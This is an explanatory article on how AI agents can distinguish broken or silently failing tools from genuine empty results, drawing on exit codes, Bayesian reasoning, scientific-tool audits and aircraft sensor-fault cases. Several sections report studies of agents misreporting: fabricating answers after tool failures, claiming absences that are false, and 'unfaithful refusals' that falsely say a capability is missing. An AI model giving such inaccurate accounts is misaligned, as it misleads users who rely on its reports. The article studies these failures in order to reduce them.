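# How AI agents can tell a broken tool from a true negative result

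## When "nothing found" is evidence and when it is not

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and reading what they return. Much of an agent's work is checking, such as running test suites, searching files and databases, and scanning code for security holes. Many of these checks come back empty. An empty result can mean that there was nothing to find or that the tool didn't work, and the agent may see the same text in both cases. People had the same problem with smoke detectors, laboratory assays and sonar before language models existed.

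Suppose a developer asks an agent whether a project uses any software packages with known security flaws. The agent makes a tool call, naming a scanner and the folder to scan. A program surrounding the model runs the scanner and returns the output as text, in this case an empty list. The natural reply is "No vulnerabilities found," and it may well be true. But the agent would probably give the same reply if the scanner had looked in the wrong folder.

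### Three states behind one output

The scanner may have worked on a project that has no flaws, worked but missed a flaw, or not worked at all. The first two are negative findings, one correct and one mistaken, because a working scanner checked the project and found nothing. The third is an instrument failure, because the scanner did not perform the check that its output appears to report.

Even a working instrument normally misses some targets. Its sensitivity is the probability that it reports a target that is present, and this can be surprisingly low. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had language models read the records of agents' test runs and flag those in which a broken tool or environment had interfered with the test. Measured against human graders, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.74 (interval 0.42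 to 1.00) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a sensitivity of 0.17 (0.00 to 0.46). The intervals are very wide because confirmed cases were rare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records without crashing but missed most of the confirmed cases.

An instrument failure had consequences at the credit bureau Equifax. In March 2017, its security team received a government alert about vulnerable software, and within a week the company scanned its network for remaining copies. According to a complaint described by the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, the scanner was improperly configured and did not detect the vulnerable software on part of one Equifax system. Hackers were already exploiting the flaw elsewhere.

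### What exit codes preserve and wrappers lose

A tool's reply usually has a payload, which is the content (here, the list of flaws), and a status, which shows whether the call succeeded. A command-line program gives its status as an exit code, a small number it returns to the operating system when it stops.

Some ordinary programs use this number with care. The GNU manual for grep, which searches text for a pattern, assigns 0 to a match, 1 to no match and 2 to an error. pytest's *Exit codes*, a reference page for a Python testing program, lists seven codes, including one for runs that collected no tests. That code matters because a run of zero tests also has zero failures. Security scanners make a similar distinction. Google's *Output*, the manual page for OSV-Scanner, lists a code for finding no packages and gives the likely cause as a scan that picked up no files. Snyk's competing scanner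 has a code for detecting no supported files or projects.

| Program | Found something | Looked, found nothing | Had nothing to look at | Did not run properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grep | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| pytest | 1 (some tests failed) | 0 | 5 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| OSV-Scanner | 1 | 0 | 128 | 127 |
| Snyk's scanner | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

An agent has to know which program it is running, because an exit code of 0 means a match for grep but a clean result for checkers such as OSV-Scanner. Even then, 0 can hide a failure. With its "quiet" option, grep exits with 0 once it has selected a line, even if an error occurred. SonarSource's *Exit codes* says that the "remediate" command in the command-line tool for SonarQube, a code-checking product, exits with 0 when the agent that would do the work is not enabled for the organisation, and only a printed message shows the difference. No exit code can distinguish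 a clean project from one whose problems the tool missed, because OSV-Scanner's 0, for example, means only that no package matched a *known* vulnerability.

The agent sees these exit codes only if the wrapper, the code that runs the tool and turns its output into text for the model, passes them on. When someone asks OSV-Scanner for JSON, a structured text format, it writes the results to one output stream and everything else to another, so that people can save the results to a file without stray messages. A wrapper that keeps only the results stream discards both the messages and the exit code. The model can then receive the same empty result whether the scanner found no flaws in the packages or found no packages at all.

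The Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting language models to tools, provides a standard place for the missing information, an error flag in the tool result. It recommends that the connecting software show these errors to the model so that the model can correct itself, but whoever writes the wrapper has to set the flag. Faults in the structure of the request are reported separately, and the specification makes showing them to the model optional. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, from the documentation of its TypeScript toolkit, describes them as errors the model never sees.

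### Signalled and unsignalled failures

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) distinguish signalled from unsignalled failures. In a signalled failure, such as a timeout or a server error, the status shows that the call failed. In an unsignalled failure, the status indicates success but the payload is empty, corrupted, cut short or otherwise useless. One of their test payloads has the status "ok", no data, and a message that the query ran and returned no rows. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, on both kinds of failure, with instructions typical of a deployed product. It answered dishonestly in none of the signalled cases. In the unsignalled cases, it did so for 3.5% of truncated replies, 8.1% of empty results and 45.3% of replies with values blanked out as "redacted".

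That 8.1% may make the model look better than it is. The questions were about things like an account balance, which every account has, so a reply with no rows is suspicious. But zero is an ordinary answer to "how many known flaws does this project have?", so an empty reply from a broken tool would not look wrong.

Web services produce the same ambiguity on a large scale. A web server marks a successful reply with status 200, but Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *SilentProbe* that such a reply can still be misleading. They queried a commercial people-search service for staff at companies of a certain size. The service returned 28,417 results when the seniority was written as "vp" and zero when it was written as "vice_president". The second reply also had status 200 and no error, so an agent could easily conclude that these companies have no vice presidents.

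The service could fix this case by rejecting any term outside its vocabulary. But *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that an explicit error flag works only for tools that can detect their own failure, which a search tool cannot do.

### What one empty result is worth

Probability theory can tell the developer exactly how reassuring an empty list is, given three numbers. Let p be the probability, before the scan, that the project has a defect. Let s be the scanner's sensitivity when it works. Let f be the probability that the scanner is dead, meaning it prints an empty list whatever the project contains. For simplicity, assume the scanner never raises a false alarm.

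If the project is clean, the list is certain to be empty. If there is a defect, the list can be empty in two ways: the scanner works and misses the defect, with probability (1 − f)(1 − s), or the scanner is dead, with probability f. Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis into the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence, then yields:

P(defect | nothing found) = p[(1 − f)(1 − s) + f] / ( p[(1 − f)(1 − s) + f] + 1 − p )

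Suppose the probability of a defect is 30% before the scan (p = 0.3) and a working scanner detects 95% of defects (s = 0.95). If the scanner never fails (f = 0), an empty list lowers the probability of a defect to about 2%. The probability falls only to 6% if the scanner fails one time in ten, and to 18% if it fails half the time. If it always fails (f = 1), the probability stays at 30% because an empty list provides no information.

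Of 1,000 such projects, 300 have a defect. With f = 0.1, the scanner is dead for 30 of those 300, and it works on the other 270 but misses 13 or 14. Dead scans therefore account for more than two thirds of the missed defects, even though the scanner works 90% of the time. When sensitivity is already this high, reliability matters more than further gains in sensitivity. Raising sensitivity to 1.0 would only lower the chance of a defect, given an empty list, from 6% to 4%.

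By contrast, an empty result from a poor instrument is weak evidence, even when there are no dead runs. With p = 0.3, no dead runs and the sensitivities that Mohl and colleagues measured, the formula gives a 10% chance of a problem after an empty result from the better reader. After one from the weaker reader, the chance is 26%, barely below the initial 30%. Both readers also raised false alarms, which would push these figures up a little.

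The starting probability of a defect also determines how strongly an empty list suggests that the scanner is dead. With f = 0.1 and p = 0.3, an empty list raises the probability of a dead scanner from 10% to 13%, a change few people would act on. If the chance of a defect was already 90%, say because an alert had just named software that the company runs, an empty list raises the probability of a dead scanner to 43%.

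An empty result is stronger evidence when the tool reports its failures. Suppose a scanner breaks on half of all runs but exits with an error in nine out of ten breakdowns. Among the runs without errors, about 9% are hidden breakdowns, and an empty list leaves a 5.5% chance of a defect. A scanner that breaks on only one run in ten, but always silently, leaves a 5.9% chance. The first scanner gives slightly better evidence even though it breaks five times as often, because most of its failures are visible. If a wrapper discards the first scanner's errors and returns an empty list instead, the chance of a defect goes back up to 18%. A tool that cannot fail visibly therefore gives weak negative evidence, because every one of its breakdowns has to be counted among its empty results.

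Running the scan again may not help. A misconfigured scanner returns the same empty list every time, so how much an agent should update on repeated results depends on whether the failures are independent.

### Where the failure probability comes from

The formula's weak point is f, which somebody has to estimate, often with little evidence. The search for Air France flight 447, lost over the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how much that estimate can matter. In 2010, the French air-accident investigators brought in statisticians to work out where the wreck probably lay, given where earlier searches had failed to find it. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method, which led to the wreck after two years of failed searches.

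Aircraft and ships found no debris in the first six days. For each possible crash site, Stone and colleagues calculated q, the probability that a properly working search would have missed the debris. They found it hard to believe that such a search would find nothing for so long, so they assigned a probability of 0.7 to the search having been ineffective for some unknown reason. The chance of finding nothing at a given site was then 0.7 + 0.3q, which is the bracket in the formula above with f = 0.7 and q in place of 1 − s. Even if q was zero, six days of finding nothing could reduce a site's weight by at most 30% relative to an unsearched site.

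Stone and colleagues trusted the next search more. Two ships had listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders. From earlier crashes, Stone and colleagues estimated that a single beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving. They also allowed for the two beacons failing together, and their figures imply about a 16% chance that both had failed. They gave the ships a 0.77 chance of detecting at least one beacon within range, so hearing nothing cut the weight of every site the ships had passed to 0.23 of its former value. The wreck was in the area the ships had covered. Investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, and it produced no signal.

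The investigators planned the 2011 search from the main map, which allowed for dead beacons and so had not ruled that area out. They found the wreck within a week. Stone and colleagues had also drawn an alternative map, because they were uneasy about the beacons. It assumed that both had failed, and the wreck lay in one of its high-probability areas. They later wrote that they should have treated beacon failure and the wreck's location as joint unknowns from the start. They had better reason to trust the sonar searches, which had picked up oil drums and other small objects on the seabed. That was close to a known-answer test, which tries an instrument on something it should find.

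### Noticing and reporting

The agent with the empty list has to notice that the scanner may have failed and tell the developer truthfully what happened. An agent can do either without the other.

Li and colleagues tested models from query to final answer on services that failed silently. The models detected the failure in 12% of cases, and in 41% they told the user that something did not exist when it did. Making an agent more honest would not prevent this error if it sincerely believes what it reports, as it may when it mistakes a failed query for a real absence, so it needs to be more suspicious of empty results.

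Sethi and colleagues describe the opposite case in some answers, which they label "unfaithful refusals". The model receives an unreadable balance and withholds it, which suggests that it detected a problem, but then it tells the user that it cannot look up balances, when in fact it can and the lookup failed. These answers were rare, under 2% of responses with a neutral prompt, but more suspicion would not prevent them.

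*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines a failure as silent if the call appears to succeed, the information is inadequate for the task, and nobody adequately discloses the limitation to the user or agent downstream. For example, a service might return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". This definition suits an audit of whole systems, but it is less useful for working out what to repair because it doesn't distinguish an agent that overlooked the cut-off from one that noticed it and didn't mention it.

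*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues that people or systems that use an agent's output can recover if the agent plainly states that the data is unavailable, but not if it invents an answer that nobody knows to question. In the paper's experiments, between 6% and 26% of the runs with a tool fault ended in a confident fabrication.

An agent can report a tool failure truthfully without abandoning the task. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents know when to stop, accepts an answer after a critical tool failure if the agent reports the failure and states that it cannot produce a reliable result, or if it clearly labels the parts it could not verify. It does not accept a workaround that the agent presents as complete.

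An agent can also report accurately even if it has not noticed a problem, as long as it states only what it observed. "The scanner returned an empty list, and I have not confirmed that it read the project's package files" is true whether the project is clean, the scanner missed a flaw or the scanner never ran. An empty list alone is not enough to support the claim "The project has no known vulnerabilities."

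## How checking tools fail while appearing to work

A check passes through several pieces of software before the agent sees an answer. In the vulnerability scan, the agent writes the arguments, such as the folder name. The scanner then compares the project's packages with a database of known flaws, and the wrapper phrases the result for the model, shortening it if it is long. Any of these steps can go wrong and the result can still look normal.

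### Arguments the tool ignores

The people-search service that found no "vice_president" also dropped a range of company sizes when Li and colleagues wrote it in a format the service did not recognise. It returned 160,884 records with status 200, most of them from companies outside the range. Li and colleagues consider this more dangerous than a false zero, because an empty result at least looks suspicious to a careful reader.

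Many online services can ignore a misnamed filter and return unfiltered results without warning. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tried plausible but wrong filter names on 15 APIs, the interfaces programs use to query online services. Ten of them sometimes returned the same count as an unfiltered query. For example, the US biomedical service NCBI expects "human[orgn]" inside the search term, but a caller might reasonably write "organism=human" instead. An agent checking whether any human records exist could then count mouse records and wrongly conclude that they do.

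Other tools skip input they cannot handle. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) gave scanners a list of software components that included a vulnerable one. Several scanners did not support one common type of component identifier and left out the vulnerability without a warning. Two scanners missed it under another type of identifier because the list omitted the component's version, an optional field. One product, FOSSA, displayed the unsupported identifiers in its web interface, so a developer could assume that the scan had covered those components.

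### Checks that never run

A test suite can pass because its tests did not run. Pytest finds test files by matching their names against patterns, so it never collects a file whose name doesn't match (pytest, *Changing standard (Python) test discovery*). It has an exit code for collecting no tests, but returns it only when it finds none at all. If a project has 40 test files and one has the wrong name, pytest runs the other 39 and exits with 0 if they pass. Python developer rbcollins (2013) raised this problem when proposing an error for empty test suites, asking what would happen if the search found one test when there should be thousands.

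Python's test runner, unittest, used to exit with 0 even when it found no tests. In *Unittest*, a discussion that led to a change in Python 3.12, a developer explained that tests can move between versions of a package, so the runner finds none in the old location. In *Unittest picking up no test is flagged as a failure with python 3.12*, Kulkarni reported that one package's test in the Ubuntu operating system had run zero tests for at least three releases, and Ubuntu had counted each run as a success. When Kulkarni ran the package's tests directly, many seemed to fail.

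Treating zero tests as an error can cause false alarms, as Véronneau (2022) anticipated in *pybuild* when requesting this rule for the Debian operating system. Another developer, Stefano Rivera, later rebuilt 6,440 Debian packages with the rule, and 1,124 of the logs contained "NO TESTS RAN". Rivera agreed that most of these packages almost certainly had no tests to run, so most of the new errors would have been false alarms. The project was still not ready to apply the rule to every build, according to Debian's mailing-list message *pybuild-autopkgtest NO TESTS RAN should trigger a failure* (2025).

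A check can also crash without anyone seeing the error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system whose audit tested a list of conditions that should always hold. The audit's summary counted only checks with the status "fail", but a check that crashed had the status "error", so the summary printed "all invariants hold" even though many checks had crashed. In the same system, 67 checks had their code in a field that the program did not read. For months, the program ran an empty string for each of them, which always succeeds. The developers found out only when they sabotaged a new check and it still passed.

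Error messages also lose detail as programs pass them along. In one incident in that system, a model provider replied that free quota had run out. The next program wrapped the reply in a general server error, another never read the body of that error, and the last passed on little more than the error code. Anyone reading the final message could see that something had failed, but not why.

After an agent changes something, it often relies on the tool's success message to confirm that the change took effect. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) classifies 833 faults in servers that provide tools to agents. These include success messages after a tool had failed, and changes that the server never saved. An agent could therefore report that it saved a record when no such record exists, and some benchmarks deliberately leave changes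 unsaved to test for this.

A tool can also appear to fail when it has worked. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a command with a three-second limit came back as timed out but kept running and finished. An agent that trusted the message and tried again would do the work twice.

### Data the tool never sees

A scanner can run without errors and still miss a published flaw if its database is out of date or incomplete. NIST, the US standards agency, previously aimed to add a product list and other details to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database. Since April 15, 2026, it has done so only for priority entries, because submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. It also moved its backlog of older entries into a "Not Scheduled" category (NIST, 2026). *VulCPE* (2025) explains that some scanners match software against NIST's product lists, while others use data from vendors.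 A scanner that depends on NIST's lists can't match software to an entry that lacks one, so it can return no results for a flaw that is already public.

Search tools have similar blind spots. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for search*, its code search covers only files under 384 KB on a project's default branch. The sample reply in the documentation has no field for either limit, but it does have one for timeouts. If a search runs out of time, GitHub returns the matches found so far and marks the results as possibly incomplete.

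GitHub is less helpful about access rights. Like pytest's exit code, its search reports a total failure but doesn't report a partial one. Searching a single repository that the user cannot read produces an error. But if the user searches two repositories and can read only one, GitHub returns results from that one and no error. An agent looking for a leaked password could therefore get a clean result that seems to cover both.

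### Results the wrapper cuts short

Wrappers often shorten long results to save space in the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) measured the losses in an agent that diagnoses computer faults. Over 720 runs, the software around the model shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, even though the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the window.

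One system cut each result at a fixed length before passing it to the model. Because the fields always came in the same order, it kept removing the same ones. Among the cut results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%. When Sehgal and colleagues replayed a result from a real deployment, the cut removed all 128 records in the list that contained the culprit.

The agent could sometimes work around the truncation. In a controlled experiment, it named the culprit in 15 of 15 runs with truncated results and 14 of 15 with complete ones, but truncation raised the typical number of tool calls from 53 to 68. That culprit was very active and also appeared in other results. In the deployment example, where the culprit was harder to spot, the agent succeeded in three of six runs with complete results and none of five with truncated ones. The samples are small, but they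 suggest that truncation does the most harm when the missing evidence appears nowhere else.

An agent that sees a marker showing that output was truncated can respond by narrowing its query. In *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, 76.9% of agents' next actions narrowed the query when the truncated output included advice on how to do so. When the output had only a marker, 44.0% did, though that figure comes from 50 cases.

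The notice also has to be where the agent will use it. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes a calendar search that returned at most five events. The tool's description gave this limit, but when five events came back, the model treated them as the complete list.

### Where failures arose in ToolUniverse

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* looked for such losses in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. A language model compared the documentation, APIs and wrappers of 63 databases and other resources, and proposed places where information might be lost. An agent then ran research queries aimed at each suspected failure, usually three or five times, and a language model judged the results. Two authors reviewed 198 test cases from 15 of the resources by hand, repeating the calls themselves. They confirmed 91 failures and found that the other 107 were false positives.

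Of the 91 confirmed failures, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. The remaining 14 included database limitations, misreadings by the agent, and three cases whose source could not be determined. The agent therefore rarely caused the problem, though it often failed to mention that results might be incomplete.

Completeness problems were the most common, but they made up only 28 of the 134 issues in these cases. Typically, an API or wrapper offered only part of what the database's website did. A reply with a missing field can still be well formed, so it raises no error. The study was also more likely to find such gaps because it began by comparing websites, APIs and wrappers.

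When a clinical trial has not published its results, the ClinicalTrials.gov website displays "No Results Posted", but the ToolUniverse wrapper returns a success status and an empty list of outcomes, which a failed lookup could equally produce. In another case, the agent caused the empty result itself by searching the same site for "FDAAA 801 violations" when the correct term was "FDAAA 801".

The 91 confirmed cases do not give a failure rate for scientific tools. The paper describes the 15 resources both as a random selection and as ones chosen because they had suspected failures. Some cases are also missing features, which do not give an agent a false answer because the agent cannot call them. For example, KEGG, a biology database, offers pathway-mapping tools on its website but not through its API.

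### Accurate results in misleading words

The tool can do its job correctly and the wrapper can still describe the result badly. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied this in a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents, used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The problem lay in the formatters, the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model. Jeffries found four families of defect:

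- **Scope.** A tool for finding words in a document read at most the first 1,000,000 characters of each field. If it found nothing, its output still said "Searched the FULL text". In one document the search term began at character 1,000,072.
- **Completeness.** A search by date fetched at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". For 1920, the archive held 4,772.
- **Uncertainty.** A draft version of the word-finding tool estimated page numbers from a word's position in the text and presented them as exact. Reviewers caught this before release.
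- **Provenance.** Documents and page scans had separate numbering systems, and the output did not show which one a number belonged to. Nearly every document number was also a valid scan number for something else. In one real incident, the agent cited a document number as a scan and so pointed to the wrong item.

Jeffries then tested how much the wording mattered. For each of 40 cases, 10 per family, he gave agents the same question and tool result in two wordings, one with the defect and one with the missing information restored. Three models answered each version five times, for 1,200 runs. The main results leave out eight cases that he used to refine the grading. He counted an answer as an overclaim if it made a claim that the database contradicted or the evidence could not support, even if the agent had no way to know this.

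He also tested verifiers, which are language models that check an agent's answer against the tool output. For each case, he wrote one false answer and gave it to three verifiers with each version of the output.

| Defect family | Overclaims, defective wording | Overclaims, repaired wording | False answers accepted, defective wording | False answers accepted, repaired wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
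| Scope | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Completeness | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Provenance | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

In the first three families, overclaims fell by 62 to 92 percentage points, and the verifiers switched from accepting the false answer to rejecting it all 90 times. Since the answer stayed the same, only the wording of the tool output can explain the switch.

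The user asked for a scan number, but the output contained only a document number. Answers about provenance hardly improved even when the output labelled it as a document number, and only 7 of 120 correctly said that no scan number was there. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the difference between the two kinds of number, for example by rejecting a document number where a scan number belongs.

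Some of the repaired wording added instructions as well as facts, so the experiment cannot show how much the facts alone helped. In the scope example that Jeffries prints, the repaired text includes the instruction "do NOT tell the user it is absent", whereas the defective text allows the agent to say that the term does not appear in the transcript. The provenance example adds only a label, which may partly explain why that family improved so little.

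The agents also had only one tool result and one chance to answer, whereas a deployed agent could search again. Jeffries built the cases around known defects, so the percentages do not measure how often such errors happen in normal use.

### Failures that leave no trace in the output

The tool would have returned "Found 20 document(s)" whether the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920 or 4,772. The text is no evidence either way, however capable the reader is, just like an empty list from a scanner that always fails. An agent might suspect that a round number like 20 is a limit, but that suspicion comes from knowing how search tools usually work. A second model that reads the same output has no further evidence.

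Jeffries tested what verifiers need to catch false answers. He gave each of two verifiers the same 46 false answers, which agents had written after reading defective scope or completeness wording. The verifiers accepted 96% when asked whether the tool output supported the answer, and 98% when asked whether the answer was correct. When he supplied the missing facts, they still accepted 61% if asked only about support, but rejected every answer if asked about correctness. A verifier asked only about support can reasonably ignore facts from elsewhere, so the question partly explains the 61%.

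*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* found a similar pattern with ignored filters. With no safeguard, agents answered wrongly in 74% of cases with a silent fault. Adding a language-model judge that could block answers lowered this only to 71%. When the judge also received the results of separate checks on the record counts, the error rate fell to 6%. One of these checks changes a filter's value and tests whether the count changes too. When the judge had this evidence but could only advise the agent, the error rate was still 71%.

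Reading the logs afterwards may not help either. Sehgal and colleagues point out that a log usually records what reached the model, so it doesn't show anything lost earlier.

The tool's source code can supply the missing evidence. Jeffries wrote a prompt asking a coding agent to compare what each tool does with what it reports. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent system, the agent found a tool that searched only recent messages and reported any older message as "not found". The maintainers have since accepted a fix.

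## Detecting a faulty sensor from its readings

Control engineers can often check a sensor's reading against other evidence, which an agent with only one tool result lacks. An aircraft, for example, carries many sensors that measure physically related quantities, so a wrong reading from one often conflicts with readings from others.

### Kinds of fault

Suppose a thermometer hangs in a room kept at 20 °C, and its readings normally scatter by about half a degree. It can go wrong in several standard ways.

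| Fault | Effect on the readings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A constant error | 21.7, 22.3, 21.9 |
| Drift | An error that grows slowly | 20.1 this week, 20.9 next month |
| Stuck value | No change at all | 20.3, 20.3, 20.3 |
| Dropout | Missing readings | 20.4, nothing, nothing |
| Extra noise | Right on average, but too scattered | 17.2, 22.9, 19.6 |

Sensor dropout is obvious if the missing readings are left blank. Some systems fill them with zeros or repeat the last good reading, which removes the explicit sign of failure.

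Engineers distinguish three tasks. Detection establishes that something is wrong, isolation finds the faulty component, and identification estimates the nature and size of the fault. Chow (1980), in the MIT doctoral thesis *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, points out that an operator with a spare sensor mainly needs to know which sensor failed, while one without a spare has to keep using the degraded sensor and so also needs to know how large its error is.

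### Residuals and the innovation test

Most detection methods start from a residual, the difference between a reading and the value that a model or other sensors predict. If nothing is wrong, residuals average zero. A fault changes them in a characteristic way, which engineers call its signature. Chow splits the design of a detector into two parts: producing residuals that show faults clearly, and deciding when a residual is large enough to act on.

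Residuals often come from a Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a changing quantity by alternating between prediction and correction. Suppose the filter combines its last estimate with a model of the room's heating and predicts 20.0 °C, with a variance of 0.11. The thermometer's usual half-degree scatter gives its noise a variance of 0.25. The two errors are independent, so the difference between the reading and the prediction, called the innovation, should have a variance of 0.11 + 0.25 = 0.36.

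The thermometer now reads 21.6, so the innovation is 1.6. The test squares it and divides by the variance:

1.6² / 0.36 = 7.1

If the thermometer and the model are both sound and the errors follow a normal distribution, this statistic exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. It exceeds this reading's value of 7.1 less than 1% of the time, so the reading fails the test. At the 5% threshold, any reading outside about 18.8 to 21.2 would fail. When a reading passes, the filter moves its estimate towards it by a fraction of the innovation, here 0.11/0.36, or 31%.

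A 5% threshold is too loose for most uses, because a thermometer read once a second would raise about three false alarms a minute. Raising the threshold to 10.8 would reduce that to roughly one every 17 minutes, but then the reading of 21.6 would pass.

A failed test also doesn't show what caused the failure. The thermometer may be faulty, or somebody may have turned on an oven that the model doesn't include.

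### Why a stuck sensor passes

Suppose the thermometer is stuck at 20.3 °C. The innovation is 0.3 and the statistic is 0.09/0.36 = 0.25, far below any usual threshold. Each accepted reading pulls the estimate towards 20.3, so later innovations tend to be even smaller. If the heating then breaks down and the room cools to 15 °C, the statistic stays low, because the model's prediction is still based on working heating and the thermometer still reads 20.3, so both are about 5 °C too high.

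The innovation test flags readings that are too far from the prediction, but detecting a stuck sensor requires a test for readings that vary too little. Healthy readings should have a variance of at least 0.25 from noise alone, and any real change in temperature adds to that. In a sample of 20 independent readings, the measured variance of a healthy thermometer would fall below about 0.10 only one time in a hundred. A frozen thermometer has a variance of zero, so it fails the test.

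This works only if the noise is large enough to appear in the output. A working thermometer that rounds to the nearest five degrees could show 20 all day.

Airlines have searched old flight data for sensors whose readings stayed constant when they should have changed. After two sensors froze on an Airbus A321 in 2014, German accident investigators received several analyses of how often individual sensors had done this during flights, according to BFU's *Interim Report* (2015). The analyses used different algorithms, which the investigators did not know in full.

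### Parity relations

A residual can be computed without predicting the true value. Two thermometers in the same room should agree whatever the temperature is, so the difference between their readings is a residual. Engineers call an equation that relates readings in this way a parity relation.

Chow gives a general way to find them. Collect the readings in a column Y, and let x be the unknown state of the system. After subtracting the effect of any known inputs, a healthy and noise-free system gives Y = Cx, where the matrix C describes how each reading depends on the state. Now look for a row of weights w such that wC = 0. It follows that

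wY = wCx = 0

for every possible x. The unknown state cancels out, and anything left over comes from noise, an error in the model or a fault.

Three thermometers in one room give three readings of one unknown temperature, which leaves two independent relations, y₁ − y₂ = 0 and y₁ − y₃ = 0. An error of size b in thermometer 1 changes the two differences from (0, 0) to (b, b). The same error in thermometer 2 gives (−b, 0), and in thermometer 3 it gives (0, −b). Nonzero differences therefore reveal a fault, and their pattern identifies which thermometer has it.

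Sensors can check each other even if they measure different things. A speed sensor can check an accelerometer, for example, because an object's velocity should equal its earlier velocity plus its acceleration multiplied by the time between them. Chow shows that even a single sensor has a parity relation with its own past readings and the system's inputs, provided the model of the system is exact.

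How someone uses a relation affects which faults remain visible. Chow describes three ways of using the one between velocity and acceleration. Suppose the speed sensor suddenly starts reading 2 m/s too high:

- Comparing each speed with the one just before it gives a residual of 2 once. After that, both speeds contain the same error, it cancels, and the residual returns to zero.
- Starting from one early speed reading and then adding up the accelerations keeps the residual at 2. But the accelerometer's noise adds up too, so this works only for a limited time or with regular restarts.
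- A filter that corrects its prediction after each reading keeps the noise under control but gradually absorbs the error. If it corrects by half the residual each time, the residual goes 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25.

An operator who misses the single spike in the first of these gets no further warning, although the sensor is still wrong.

Some relations are also more trustworthy than others. An aircraft's acceleration is exactly the rate of change of its velocity. Aerodynamics also links the two, because air resistance and lift depend on speed, but engineers know that link only from measurements, and it can be quite inaccurate. Chow recommends basing residuals on the relations least sensitive to noise and modelling errors. In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, Chow and Willsky turned this into a minimax problem, in which they choose the relation whose worst-case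 error is smallest.

### Catching slow drift

A drifting sensor may never produce one reading bad enough to fail an innovation test. Its errors do all lean the same way, though, so a test can add them up. The cumulative-sum test divides each residual by its standard deviation to get z, and then updates a running total:

S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

The test adds each residual z to a running total, subtracts 0.5, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative, so the total stays near zero while the residuals scatter around zero. If z takes the values 1.2, 0.4, 1.5 and 0.9, the total goes from zero to 0.7, 0.6, 1.6 and 2.0. It climbs even though none of these residuals would fail a 5% test alone. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a chosen limit. A second total tracks negative errors in the same way.

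With a limit of 5, a healthy sensor causes a false alarm about once every 465 readings on average. Once the drift error reaches one standard deviation, the test needs about 10 more readings to detect it. A test that evaluates each reading separately, with the same false-alarm rate, would need about 52.

Lowering the limit to 4 shortens the detection delay from about 10 readings to 8, but raises the false alarm rate from one every 465 readings to one every 168. Every detection system has some version of this trade-off because, as Chow writes, systems that respond quickly to abrupt changes are necessarily sensitive to noise.

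If a Kalman filter keeps correcting itself with readings from a drifting thermometer, its predictions will drift too, which hides much of the error. It is safer to compare the thermometer with another sensor or with a prediction that doesn't use its readings.

### Voting and common causes

With three sensors of the same kind, a system can take a majority vote and ignore the one that disagrees. This is simple and needs no model of how the system changes over time, but it requires a lot of duplicate hardware and assumes that most of the sensors are right.

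In the thermometer example, if thermometers 1 and 2 both read too high by b, the two parity relations become (0, b). They would also become (0, b) if only thermometer 3 were wrong and read too low by b, so the readings cannot distinguish the two cases. A majority vote always identifies thermometer 3 as the faulty one.

XL Airways Germany flight 888T crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. The pilots were checking the systems of a leased Airbus A320 before its return to Air New Zealand. The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls, so the flight computers normally intervene first.

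David and Sartorius (2011), who took part in the investigation at BEA, the French accident bureau, report in *Hands across the sea* that workers rinsed dust off the aircraft three days before the flight without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze at altitude. According to BEA's *Information Sheet I*, this happened in level flight at about 32,000 feet, and the two sensors did not move again. Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (2016) reproduces the findings of BEA's final report, which give the frozen values as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. These were normal angles for cruising. The monitoring system gave no warning because the sensors had stopped at nearly the same time and angle.

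According to the findings that Albright reproduces, the blockage of the two frozen sensors made the stall protections inoperative, and sensor 3 was working when the stall warning sounded. People often say that the frozen sensors outvoted the working one, but these findings do not mention a vote.

According to the BFU, the computers on the A321, a longer version of the A320, compare the angle from each of the three sensors with the average and reject any that is too far from it. As long as sensors 1 and 2 both pass, the later calculations use only those two. If the A320 followed the same rule in 2008, a correct reading from sensor 3 could not have activated the protections, even if the computers had accepted it.

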